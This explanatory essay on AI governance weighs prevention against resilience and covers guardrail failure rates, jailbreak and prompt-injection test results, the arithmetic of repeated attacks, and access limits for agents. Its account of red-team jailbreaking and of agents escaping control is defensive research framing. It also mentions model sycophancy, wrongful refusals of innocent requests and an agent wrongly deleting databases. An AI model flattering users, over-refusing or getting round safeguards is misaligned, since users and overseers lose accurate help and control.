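# Prevention and resilience in AI governance: planning for guardrails that fail

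## What prevention and resilience mean in AI governance

AI governance is the set of laws, standards, company policies and working routines that people use to try to limit harm from AI systems. Much of it is prevention, which means measures that make harmful events less likely. For example, a developer trains a model to refuse requests for malware, a hospital keeps an AI tool from accessing patient records, or a manager approves a payment before the software sends it. Resilience is the ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to harm that prevention did not stop. A hospital has some resilience if its staff can go back to paper charts for a day.

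Guardrails are the rules, training methods and filters that developers use to stop a model's unwanted outputs and actions. The argument for planning for their failure is that they will leave gaps and some of those gaps will lead to harm, so governance must also prepare to limit and repair that harm.

The last of these sentences follows from the other two only where preparation can limit or repair the harm, and that is an open question for some of the harms people fear from AI.

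### Four kinds of control

A guardrail acts on a model's behaviour, for example by training it to refuse some requests or by filtering out some prompts and answers. An access restriction limits who may use a model or which data, tools and systems it may reach. Human approval means that a person must agree before an AI system carries out an action. Response capacity is the people, tools, authority and practice an organisation needs to detect, contain and repair a failure.

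Guardrails, access restrictions and human approval are mainly preventive. The risk that remains once they are all in place is called residual risk, and response capacity exists to deal with it. The most urgent part of a response is containment, which means stopping a failure from spreading, for instance by halting a program or revoking the passwords and keys it uses. Containment matters most with agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by using tools and acting on other systems. An agent can do damage, such as deleting files, before anyone intervenes, whereas a chatbot's bad answer has no effect until somebody acts on it.

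Developers lose several of these controls when they release open-weight models. They publish the model's parameters so that anyone can run and change it, but they cannot then recall the model, filter the inputs and outputs of other people's copies, or close a user's account. Some people conclude that access to the most dangerous capabilities should be limited to a few actors, a policy known as nonproliferation. They disagree with advocates of resilience about whether nonproliferation or resilience should come first.

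Organisations usually stack their controls, a practice called defence in depth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines it as several layers of independent safeguards, so that if one fails, the others still prevent harm. Safeguards that are not independent are open to common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several controls at once, so they protect less than one would expect from their separate failure rates. For example, if a manager approves payments by email, an intruder who steals the mailbox password gets past both the login and the manager's approval.

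### From development to impact

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) splits the path from an AI system to its harmful effects into five steps: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Its running example is spear phishing, which means sending fraudulent messages written for a particular victim. Each step has a matching type of intervention just before it, and the four kinds of control can be placed along the same path.

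| Step | What happens in the spear-phishing case | Intervention just before the step | Controls that mostly act there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | A company builds a general-purpose model that can write convincing messages | Development: make the model likelier to refuse harmful requests | Guardrails put in by training |
| Diffusion | The model becomes available to many users, a criminal among them | Diffusion: release in stages, serve the model only through the developer's own interface, cut off abusers | Access restrictions on users; filters |
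| Use | The criminal automates messages to a company's staff | Avoidance: make staff names and addresses hard to find; threaten punishment | Access restrictions on data and tools |
| Initial harm | The criminal gets at sensitive information on the company's systems | Defence: train staff, flag suspect mail, let very few people open the files, and only with a colleague's approval | Human approval; access restrictions inside the company |
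| Impact | A foreign state buys the information, copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses, and people die | Remedy: make the stolen information less useful to the buyer | Response capacity |

Bernardi and colleagues call interventions at the first two steps capability-modifying, because they change which AI capabilities exist and who can get them. Interventions at the other three are adaptive. The definition of adaptation is strict on one point: it reduces the expected harm while holding fixed which capabilities people develop and how those capabilities spread. A town that builds flood defences does the same with respect to the climate, since it takes the warming as given, and the paper borrows the comparison from climate policy, where people have long distinguished cutting emissions from adapting to the warming that happens anyway. (Adaptation received 27% of climate finance on the OECD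 estimate that the paper cites. It gives no such figure for AI.)

Cars are the other precedent. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plain-language companion to the paper, recounts how road deaths began to fall around 1970, even though the number of vehicles kept growing and nobody had limited cars to a few people. Seatbelts, crumple zones and airbags contributed, as did speed limits, safety campaigns and changed attitudes to drink-driving.

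The three adaptive kinds, avoidance, defence and remedy, differ in what they assume. Avoidance assumes that the criminal can get the model and tries to make the phishing campaign harder or less attractive. One way to do this is denial. For example, a company can stop publishing its staff's contact details so that the criminal has fewer people to write to. The other way is deterrence. Bernardi and colleagues count criminal penalties as avoidance, even though a prison sentence comes after the crime, because the threat of prison can deter criminals before they send any messages.

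Defenders assume that criminals will send phishing messages. Staff training, warnings on suspicious mail and spam filters lower the chance that a message gives a criminal access. So does allowing only a handful of employees to open the most sensitive files, each with a colleague's approval.

Remedy means limiting the harm after the break-in has succeeded. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that an arms manufacturer could keep false and misleading documents on its servers, so that whoever buys the stolen files cannot rely on them. They also suggest that governments could make it less tempting for engineers to work for the buyer, since documents are seldom enough without people who know how to use them. In the companion piece, the remedy for a person who loses money to a scam is insurance or a compensation scheme. Despite the name, much of the work of remedy is done beforehand, when there is no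 incident to justify the expense. The manufacturer, for example, has to plant the decoy documents before the theft.

The paper defines initial harm, roughly, as an event that would by default leave someone worse off. "By default" allows that a good enough remedy could bring the final damage to zero. Compensation for a lost job could even exceed the lost wages. Remedies can make up for financial losses in this way, but not for the deaths at the end of the spear-phishing story, which they can only make less likely.

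### One event's prevention is another's resilience

Whether a safeguard counts as prevention or resilience depends on which event one wants to prevent. A spam filter that blocks a fraudulent message can prevent a break-in at a weapons manufacturer. For the company whose language model wrote the message, the same filter is resilience, because the company wanted to stop its model from writing the message for a criminal, and that has already happened. If the event to prevent is a foreign state copying the manufacturer's weapon, decoy documents on the manufacturer's server are also prevention.

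Bernardi and colleagues advise anyone who applies the chain to fix one use, harm or impact of interest and then work out the other steps around it. In their example, the harm is unauthorised access to a sensitive computer system. Spear phishing is one of several possible uses that can lead to it, and an employee who betrays the company is another. The possible impacts range from stolen data to an attack on physical infrastructure.

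Human approval can reasonably be classified in three ways, depending on which event is being considered. For a firm that runs an agent, approval is prevention, because the person can say no before the agent acts. Bernardi and colleagues class requirements for human oversight as defence, because in their example the dangerous use, wide reliance on AI for important decisions, has already begun. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists human-in-the-loop design among the measures that help a society keep critical functions going after an AI system has failed.

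The distinction between prevention and resilience is still useful. An organisation that runs AI agents will usually do best to draw the line at the event of an unwanted action taking effect. Guardrails, access restrictions and human approval then count as prevention and response capacity counts as resilience, which is how people who run such systems tend to need the words. As the spam filter example shows, people arguing over whether "prevention" or "resilience" deserves more money need to have the same event in mind.

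### Wildavsky's older version of the choice

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky worked through the same choice in the 1970s and 1980s, when the feared technologies were nuclear power and industrial chemicals. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) started from the premise that the evils that do appear are limited in number, while those that might appear are potentially without limit. A government that only reacts may therefore be overwhelmed by a disaster it could have avoided, while one that tries to forestall everything will use up its resources on disasters that would never have happened. They argued that where institutions are so weak, or the surroundings so precarious, that a slight error could spread into catastrophe, people need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover, and can react to the rest.

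Days after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Wildavsky (1979) gave the two strategies the names they still have, anticipation and resilience, in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist*. Anticipation means trying to find and remove dangers before they do damage, while resilience is the capacity to overcome unexpected difficulties after they occur. Wildavsky wrote that relying on resilience alone would overload the capacity to respond, so a sensible society would guard against the most likely and most dangerous evils and deal with the others as they came.

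He objected to going further than that, partly because money and attention spent on hypothetical dangers are not available when an unforeseen one arrives. A uniform response from a few large organisations is also likely to be late and wrong. He concluded that a country should not depend on any single energy source, whether nuclear or solar, so that it could still respond if something went wrong with one.

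By 1988, when he published *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky had shifted towards resilience. He still accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but held that learning from error and bouncing back is usually better. According to an Econlib article credited to him and Adam Wildavsky, anticipation requires knowing what the harm will be, how probable it is, and which remedy will prevent it without making matters worse. The article calls these requirements large and "often impossibly so". It says resilience requires much less foresight but far more general resources, such as wealth, knowledge, communication and organisational capacity, which people can use to deal with problems they did not foresee. Resilience also requires experience of harm, because people learn from it.

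In *The Rise of Resilience*, Boin, Comfort and Demchak (2010) credit Wildavsky with establishing the concept of resilience in the social sciences, but note that his book received much praise and inspired little empirical work. The preference for resilience therefore rests more on an argument about knowledge than on evidence from cases, and Wildavsky made that argument believing that the regulators of his day were far too cautious.

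In AI, some of his conditions favor resilience and others favor anticipation. Nobody can list in advance what a new general-purpose model will let its users do, which makes anticipation harder. But people can learn from errors only if the errors leave them able to learn and give them enough time before the next one. Bernardi and colleagues worry that the pace of AI development may raise problems faster than institutions can solve them, and that some paths to harm could end in permanent damage if they go unchecked even for a while.

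### "Assume breach"

Computer security routinely applies a practical version of this idea. Microsoft's *Using Zero Trust principles to protect against sophisticated attacks like Solorigate* (2021) calls it "Assume Breach", which means building processes and systems on the assumption that a breach has already happened or soon will. In practice, this requires redundant security mechanisms, constant logging of system activity, checking the logs for anomalies, and automation that lets defenders respond in near real time. Solorigate was Microsoft's name for a sophisticated intrusion into many organisations' networks. According to Microsoft, customers who had kept privileges narrow were able to protect key resources even when the attackers had got into the network, and customers with good analytics could quickly assess the attackers' behaviour and start to evict them. Microsoft sells such analytics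 and names its own product in the passage, so it has a commercial interest in this account.

The US National Security Agency's *Zero Trust Implementation Guidelines* also assume that a breach is inevitable or has probably occurred. "Zero trust" means that no user or program gets access merely because it is already inside the network. Each request needs its own authorisation, as narrow as possible, to contain the damage from a breach.

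Assuming a breach changes what access restrictions are for. A defender still locks the front door to keep intruders out, but also locks the inner doors to limit where an intruder can go once inside. The same approach applies fairly directly to AI. An operator would assume that at some point an agent will do what its training was supposed to rule out, and would decide in advance what the agent could reach when that happens and who would notice.

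### Resilience, robustness, reliability and safety

People often use reliability, robustness, safety and resilience interchangeably, but the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes them. A reliable system consistently performs its intended function under the conditions it was designed for. A robust system behaves safely across a wide range of circumstances, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. A safe system is unlikely to cause harm, whether through misuse or malfunction. These three are properties of the AI system, while resilience in the report is the ability of the society around it to "resist, absorb, recover from, and adapt to shocks and harms".

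The spear-phishing case shows how reliability, robustness and resilience differ. A model is reliable if it writes fluent, accurate messages every time, for criminals as well as anyone else. It is robust, at least against one trick, if it still refuses when the criminal presents the request as a training exercise. Resilience is the manufacturer's ability to find the intruder, shut the account and carry on working, which doesn't depend on the model.

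*Toward a Commonly Shared Public Policy Perspective for Analyzing Risk Coping Strategies* (Li, Taeihagh and colleagues, 2020) reports a distinction from climate policy between robust and resilient policies. Robust policies aim for stability within a specified range of uncertainty, while resilient policies aim to improve a system's capacity to adapt through learning by doing. The New Orleans levees were the robust kind of protection. They failed in Hurricane Katrina, and according to Boin and colleagues, the city's people and the political system above them then could not cope with a disaster that experts had predicted.

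The definition of resilience in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes the word "resist", which blurs the line between resilience and prevention. The report counts as resistance anything that reduces the likelihood or severity of a shock before it occurs, such as multi-factor authentication and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. In ordinary language, that is prevention. (The report's glossary has a shorter entry for resilience, without "resist".) Boin and colleagues had met the same problem in disaster studies, and they describe a continuum from preventing something bad, through preventing it from getting worse, to recovering from it. Strict definitions of resilience cover one end of that continuum, while wide definitions cover all of it. Boin and colleagues chose a wide definition, and there are good reasons to, but under it a government could spend an entire "resilience"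 budget on prevention. The argument that guardrails will leave gaps depends on the narrower sense, in which resilience starts where prevention has failed.

Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" in yet another sense, to mean a society's capacity to adapt. A society has this capacity if it can repeatedly identify and assess risks, work out possible responses, carry them out and measure whether they helped. They acknowledge that this is only one standard meaning of the word.

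### One organisation and a whole society

Resilience can also describe either a single organization or a whole society. For a company, it might mean quickly restoring a database that its AI agent has wiped. Societal resilience means keeping hospitals, elections and the power supply functioning when AI systems fail or somebody misuses them. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes a way to measure societal resilience. It distinguishes a short-term capacity to cope with a disruption, a longer-term capacity to adjust to future ones, and a capacity to transform the system itself, which can mean changing its institutions.

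The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists measures against AI-enabled cyberattacks, some of which a single firm can take alone. It can require a second login factor, segment its network to contain infections, and keep offline backups so that it can rebuild without paying a ransom. The longer-term measures, which are incentives to invest in security and the reporting of incidents to a qualified body, need someone outside the firm. The report also describes New York after Hurricane Sandy in 2012. The airports reopened fairly quickly, but this did not help passengers much, because road and rail delays kept airline employees from getting to work and flights were still late.

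According to the report, there is little concrete research on how well most resilience measures work in an AI context. Its examples come from older risks that did not involve AI.

Several 2026 publications try to connect the two scales. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats resilience both as a final pillar of risk management and as a task for companies, governments and others alike. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) extends the 2025 framework to cover AI agents and companies' role.

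*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes that the emergency response to an AI system escaping human control might include restricting or shutting down critical infrastructure, which would itself do harm. A society therefore needs resilience to its own containment measures as well as to the incident. A country that cannot function for a week without its data centres will hesitate to switch them off. The paper calls resilience an overlooked path because discussion of AI safety has concentrated "almost entirely on prevention and alignment", alignment being the effort to give AI systems the goals their makers intend.

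### "AI resilience" in 2026

Outside research, the term has become popular without a settled meaning. *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026), an article in the trade publication ITPro, reports that UK searches for "AI resilience" rose 4,500% in a year. It also reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to what it calls societal resilience, and that start-ups and large IT companies sell "AI resilience" tools. More than 50 experts gave Woollaston their views. Most defined the term from within their own discipline, and they did not entirely agree on what it means.

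Woollaston found that AI resilience means different things to different teams. For a backup and recovery team, it means restoring a system after an agent has corrupted or deleted something. For a security team, it means treating an agent as a new kind of identity, much like an employee with a login. For a governance team, it means proof for regulators. On the chain from development to impact, the backup team is concerned with remedy, and the security team mostly with access restrictions, which work earlier. The governance team's proof doesn't itself stop attacks or restore data, but a regulator may use it to check whether other measures would.

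A firm could buy a product under that label for any one of these purposes and still have nothing that serves the other two. The OpenAI Foundation's phrase refers to society at large rather than to a single firm. Boin and colleagues made the same complaint in a 2010 chapter, which opens by calling resilience a fashionable buzzword that people were applying to sports teams, the war in Iraq and a blackout in California.

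## Why guardrails are expected to be incomplete

The claim that guardrails inevitably fail may mean that every guardrail makes mistakes, that a determined attacker will eventually get past any guardrail, or that a guardrail's failure will cause serious harm. Evidence for one of these claims often does little to support the others.

Suppose a filter is meant to stop a chatbot from explaining how to make explosives, and testers send it 10,000 harmful requests, of which 10 get through. The testers have measured an error rate of 1 in 1,000, but they haven't shown that a would-be bomber could find one of those 10, because the bomber doesn't know which they are. Even if the bomber found one, the answer might be wrong or add nothing to what a library holds. Conversely, a skilled team that gets past the filter after a week's work has found a gap, but has learned almost nothing about how often the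 filter fails in ordinary use.

### Where the gaps come from

Some harms get through because nobody thought to train the model against them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) notes that developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train a model to avoid it. Developers also train models on people's ratings of their answers, but a good rating doesn't reliably mean that the answer helped. One result is sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. In the report's example, a model praises a user's haiku without mentioning that it has the wrong number of syllables. Developers did not set out to teach flattery, and a filter for dangerous content would not catch it.

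With other requests, the wording alone doesn't reveal whether the answer will do harm. Bengio and colleagues imagine a user who asks about the main weaknesses in national plans for responding to biological threats. A student, an official who has to repair those plans and a terrorist could all type the same sentence. A guardrail that checks only the sentence must either refuse the official or help the terrorist. Restricting access according to who is asking might solve this problem, but a better filter would not.

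Guardrails fail more often against adversaries, who deliberately look for errors. A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, and a universal jailbreak works across a range of harmful requests. Bengio and colleagues rate content filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse but vulnerable to some attacks. A filter that works very well with ordinary users can therefore still perform poorly against specialist attackers.

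Misconfiguration can make a well-designed guardrail ineffective, and it can also prevent testers from finding out whether a guardrail works. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, got past the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but according to The Decoder, a technology news site, a configuration problem kept AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

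Some developers also leave out protections that their competitors already use. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort and money a company puts into them, and also on which of its models the company chooses to give its best safeguards. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could find worked on some recent systems.

Open-weight models are the hardest case, because anyone who has the weights can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, put open-weight models at 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. (Xander Davies leads AISI's red team, the group that plays the attacker in its tests.)

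The most promising remedy is removing dangerous material from the training data. Bengio and colleagues report that this can be 10 times more effective at preventing harmful retraining than defences added later, though the model may also lose some useful abilities. OpenAI used some tamper-resistance techniques on its open-weight gpt-oss models, and reported that versions deliberately retrained for harm did not reach the company's "high" capability thresholds.

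Anyone who stole a closed model's weights would have the same freedom, usually with a more capable model. Bengio and colleagues report no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres might not withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

### The arithmetic of many attempts

A filter that misses 1 harmful request in 1,000 would miss about 1,000 in a million. If 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, a figure chosen purely for illustration, it would take 10 billion requests to produce a million harmful ones. Bengio and colleagues put the number of people who use leading AI systems each week at 700 million or more, so 10 billion requests would be only about 14 from each of them.

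For a single attacker, the useful number is the chance of at least one success. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The attacker averages one success per 1,000 tries, but some runs of 1,000 produce two or three, and about 37% produce none. The chance of at least one success is 9.5% after 100 tries, passes 50% at 693, and reaches 99.3% at 5,000.

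Anyone who can automate attempts to bypass a guardrail can make thousands of them. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times story carried by The Star, describes a model that refused to explain how to make a lethal mixture. After thousands of automated attempts by AISI's red team, the model gave them a list of materials and a recipe.

As long as p is above zero, the chance of success gets as close to 100% as one likes if the attacker keeps going. This is the mathematical basis for saying that a determined adversary will "eventually" find a gap. But the attacker has to be able to keep going, and a developer can interfere with that. Suppose that each failed try carries a 1 in 100 chance that the developer notices and closes the account. The chance of succeeding before the account closes is then:

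p / (p + (1 − p) × 0.01)

For p = 0.001 this is about 9%, no matter how long the attacker is willing to keep trying. If the attacker uses ten accounts in succession, it rises to about 61%. A modest ability to detect abuse therefore makes a great difference, provided that banned users cannot easily return under another name.

### When the attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is often wrong. A filter that has blocked a request once will usually block the identical request again, so a thousand repetitions may be little more likely to succeed than one. But an attacker who learns from each refusal has a better chance with every try, so the formula will understate the danger.

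Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, tested models against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as a web page. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers compromised the best performer, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and the worst, Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 94.3% of the time.

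The 2.3% could mean that every attack has the same small chance of working, about 1 in 650. In that case, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would succeed 79% of the time. It could also mean that only 2.3% of the test situations are vulnerable, in which case the figure would stay at 2.3% even after 1,000 attempts. The truth is probably somewhere in between, and the score after 15 attacks is not enough to determine where.

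Universal jailbreaks are the most complete violation of the assumption that a filter's failures are independent. Before an attacker finds one, the filter may stop 999 harmful requests in 1,000. Afterwards, it may stop hardly any requests from that attacker or anyone the attacker tells. A filter's average miss rate on a fixed set of requests doesn't measure this risk. Developers can also benefit from this dependence, because once someone reports a universal jailbreak, one fix protects every user of the models they host.

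### Misses and wrongful refusals

A developer could block every harmful request by having the model refuse everything. Short of that, a stricter filter misses fewer harmful requests but also refuses more innocent ones, which are usually far more common.

A hypothetical service receives 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its filter misses 1 in 1,000 harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1 in 200 innocent ones, so it lets through about one harmful request and refuses about 50,000 innocent ones. Only about 2% of the requests it blocks are harmful. If the developer loosens the filter so that it wrongly blocks 1 in 2,000 innocent requests but misses 1 in 100 harmful ones, wrongful refusals fall to about 5,000 and misses rise from one to ten. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on what somebody could do with the nine extra answers. It may well be worthwhile if they help with a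 fraudulent email, but it almost certainly isn't if they help with a pathogen.

A block rate quoted on its own is not very informative, because it doesn't show how often the model refuses harmless requests. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark covering weapons, political violence and financial crime, measures both. Experts wrote its more than 1,010 adversarial prompts, each of which is paired with a harmless one. A model gets one score for its tendency to produce harmful content and another for refusing harmless requests. A model that refused everything would get the best possible score on the first and the worst possible on the second.

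The trade-off also helps explain why some subjects have better protection than others. AISI suggests that misuse is easier to guard against when a subject has few innocent applications, because a strict filter then inconveniences fewer people. Computer security is harder to protect in this way because a company's own staff have to look for the same weaknesses as an intruder. In its system card for GPT-5.6, which describes the model's testing and safeguards, OpenAI argues that broad access to the model's cyber abilities would improve safety. Its tests suggested that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing weaknesses than at exploiting them in real attacks. OpenAI therefore concentrated on making malicious use at scale harder, in effect accepting that some small-scale misuse will get through.

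### What testers have found

AISI found universal jailbreaks for every system whose safeguards it tested up to late 2025. The answers its testers extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

Jailbreaking had become much harder, however. AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. With the older system, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a weakness that was already public. The newer one took more than 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a jailbreak that nobody had used before. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. It attributes the improvement to extra layers of protection, including better safety training, real-time monitoring such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and faster fixes for known jailbreaks.

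The gains were uneven. Davies reported that getting a model to help with biological misuse took 5 hours of work, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. AISI also found unevenness within one category of misuse, where models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

In 2026, AISI needed about six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. According to The Decoder, the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step agentic tasks. This does not show that safeguards had weakened since the seven-hour test, because that test concerned biology, where protection was already strongest, rather than cyberattacks. If anything, six hours compares well with the 10 minutes that Davies gave for harmful content outside biology, although the models and requests were different.

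AISI also tested GPT-5.6 before its release. Penligent, a security vendor, writes that, according to OpenAI's system card, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the attacks that AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

Expert hours may not remain a good measure of how hard a system is to jailbreak for long. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software does more of the searching for jailbreaks, attackers will spend more on computing than on skilled labour.

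FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, measures that cost in dollars. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes tests of four leading models under identical conditions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. According to the press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the testers combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones for each model. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

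| Model | Universal jailbreaks found by random search | Found with expert guidance | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

On Grok 4.5, about 6% of the random attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert-guided ones. A single miss rate for all attackers would hide how much expertise mattered.

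If the 1,500 attacks were independent draws from one large pool, zero successes would rule out, with 95% confidence, a success rate above about 0.2% for that pool. That limit would not apply to attacks from outside the pool. FAR.AI deliberately held some attacks back, and it describes its leaderboard as a floor rather than a certificate of security.

AISI's experience with GPT-5.6 fits that caution, since its experts kept finding universal jailbreaks in a model that later withstood all of FAR.AI's attacks. OpenAI's repairs before release may explain part of the difference. Another likely reason is that FAR.AI worked from documented techniques, while AISI's specialists can invent new ones.

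Guardrails also do not improve simply because models become more capable. Using data from a public competition in which people attacked AI agents, AISI compared models' scores on a standard test of ability with their resistance to attack. Differences in ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097).

Larger collections of attempts show the same mix of progress and persistent failure. Raconteur, a business publication, reports that AISI's testing of 22 models involved 1.8 million attempts and uncovered more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, or about 3.4% of attempts. Every model was vulnerable. Bengio and colleagues collected developers' reported success rates for prompt injection within 10 attempts on major models released between May 2024 and August 2025. The rates fell but stayed relatively high.

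### From a gap to serious harm

These tests measure whether a model complies with a harmful request. AISI itself warns that compliance may be a poor guide to risk, because it doesn't show whether the information is accurate or usable by a novice.

The expected number of serious harms is the number of harmful requests, times the miss rate, times the chance that a miss leads to serious harm. With a million harmful requests and a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, guardrails miss 1,000 requests. The expected number of serious harms is then 0.1 if 1 miss in 10,000 leads to serious harm, and 10 if 1 in 100 does. Safeguard tests can narrow down the miss rate, but they don't measure the chance that a miss leads to serious harm, which accounts for this hundredfold difference.

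Some indirect evidence comes from AISI, which asked people without a scientific background to write laboratory protocols for viral recovery. Those who used leading AI models had 4.7 times higher odds of producing a feasible protocol than those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). That is a substantial advantage at one stage of a dangerous project, writing the instructions. Whoever follows them also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and must avoid getting caught.

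In cybersecurity, a model's answer can lead to harm more directly, because an agent may carry out the attack itself. Penligent notes that the GPT-5.6 jailbreaks supported long tasks, such as finding weaknesses and writing programs to exploit them, and appeared not to reduce the model's performance on public hacking benchmarks.

The industry has begun to rate the severity of jailbreaks separately from their likelihood. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has drafted a rating system for cyber jailbreaks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes one pair of scores for severity and another for likelihood, each running from zero to three. Severity depends on how much capability the attacker gains and how widely the jailbreak applies, while likelihood depends on how easy it is to discover and deploy.

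The most important score is the capability gain. A jailbreak that helps someone flood a website with traffic may score zero, because criminals can already buy that service on the black market. A score of three means that the jailbroken model performs about as well as one with no safeguards. The Forum is still taking comments on the draft and advises people not to rely on it yet. Under the draft's scoring, a universal jailbreak can completely defeat the guardrail and still give an attacker very little.

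### What delay and deterrence are worth

A defender of guardrails can accept every test result so far and still argue that guardrails are useful. AISI's red team consists of specialists whose job is to break models, and most people who want to misuse a model have less skill and patience. If an attack takes a specialist seven hours instead of 10 minutes, many others will give up, or make so many attempts that the developer notices them.

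Developers have also put serious resources into finding and fixing jailbreaks. OpenAI reports that it used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on A100 chips, a type of AI processor, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 (about 80 years on a single chip). It planned to continue the search after release and to reproduce, fix and retest reported jailbreaks. Each repair may stop only one attack, but it means the next attacker has to find a different one.

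Delaying an attacker can be useful even if the attack eventually succeeds. AISI argues that strong safeguards on the most capable systems give defenders time to prepare before dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available. How much time they have, and whether anyone uses it well, are separate questions.

FAR.AI's results both support and limit this defence. A cost above $14,200 would deter a casual attacker but is unlikely to deter a foreign intelligence service. If Claude Fable 5 refuses, however, an attacker can try Grok 4.5, where FAR.AI put the cost of a working cyber jailbreak at $24. Deterrence therefore depends on the least protected model that is capable enough for the attacker's purpose. If only the best-protected models are capable enough, their safeguards still matter a great deal.

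FAR.AI also found that every weakness in its tests belonged to a known class of attack against which other developers already used defences. Those particular failures were avoidable, which is a problem for the view that failure is inevitable. If a developer has skipped protections that its competitors already use, the most useful next step is probably to install them, and calling failure inevitable could give that developer an excuse not to.

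### How far "inevitably" is justified

For a narrow enough task, a guardrail might never fail. A program that can only display train times, for example, needs no filter for bomb-making instructions. General-purpose models are harder to guard because people can ask them almost anything, and the same answer can be harmless for one person and dangerous for another. Researchers are working on mathematical proofs that a model meets certain safety conditions. According to Bengio and colleagues, such proofs assume that testing conditions match real use, and nobody can yet scale them to large models. Until that changes, it is fair to say that a general-purpose model's guardrails will inevitably make some mistakes across millions of users.

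The claim about determined attackers is a generalisation from past results. AISI's specialists have so far succeeded against every model they have tested, and an organisation would be unwise to bet that its own model will be the exception. But the claim depends heavily on the attackers being determined. Attackers with public techniques and a few thousand dollars failed against two of the four models that FAR.AI tested, and others will lose their accounts before they succeed. A planner should ask who might attack, how many tries they could make, and how long the guardrail would delay them.

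Most guardrail failures probably cause little harm, and some jailbreaks only unlock information that anyone could find elsewhere, so it is not justified to say that failures will inevitably cause serious harm. The case for preparing doesn't depend on serious harm being inevitable. A hospital, for example, buys a backup generator because a power cut is likely enough, and would be bad enough, to justify the price.

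## Access restrictions and the time they buy

When a guardrail fails, the damage depends largely on who is using the model and what the model can reach. "Access restriction" covers limits on both. Limits on users include releasing a model in stages, vetting the organisations that apply for it and checking customers' identities. Limits on reach determine which files an AI system can open, which machines it can connect to and what it can change there. Either kind of limit can exist without the other, since a vetted bank may still give an agent full access to its payment system, and a chatbot open to everyone may have no access to anything outside the conversation.

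### Limits on what an agent can reach

The basic rule is least privilege, which means a person or program should have only the rights the current task requires. An agent that answers questions about invoices needs to read them, but not to change them or open the payroll. An operator can also put the agent on an isolated network, where it can connect only to approved machines, and give it short-lived credentials, keys that expire after perhaps 15 minutes. A thief who copies such a key has little time to use it, and a forgotten agent soon loses its rights. Many software teams also keep a test system separate from the production system that customers use, and an agent can do much of its work on the test system.

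Suppose an online shop asks an agent to delete an old database called "customers-old". The agent mistakenly tells the system to delete everything whose name begins with "customers", which includes the test copy, the live database and the nightly backups.

| The agent's rights | What the command deletes | What the shop has to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Nothing, because the system rejects the command | Read the error message and correct the command |
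| Write access to a test copy | The test copy | Make a new copy, which takes perhaps 20 minutes |
| Administrator rights over live data, but not backups | The live database | Close for some hours, restore last night's backup and lose up to a day's orders |
| Administrator rights over live data and backups | The live database and every backup | Piece the records together from emails and bank statements, if it can |

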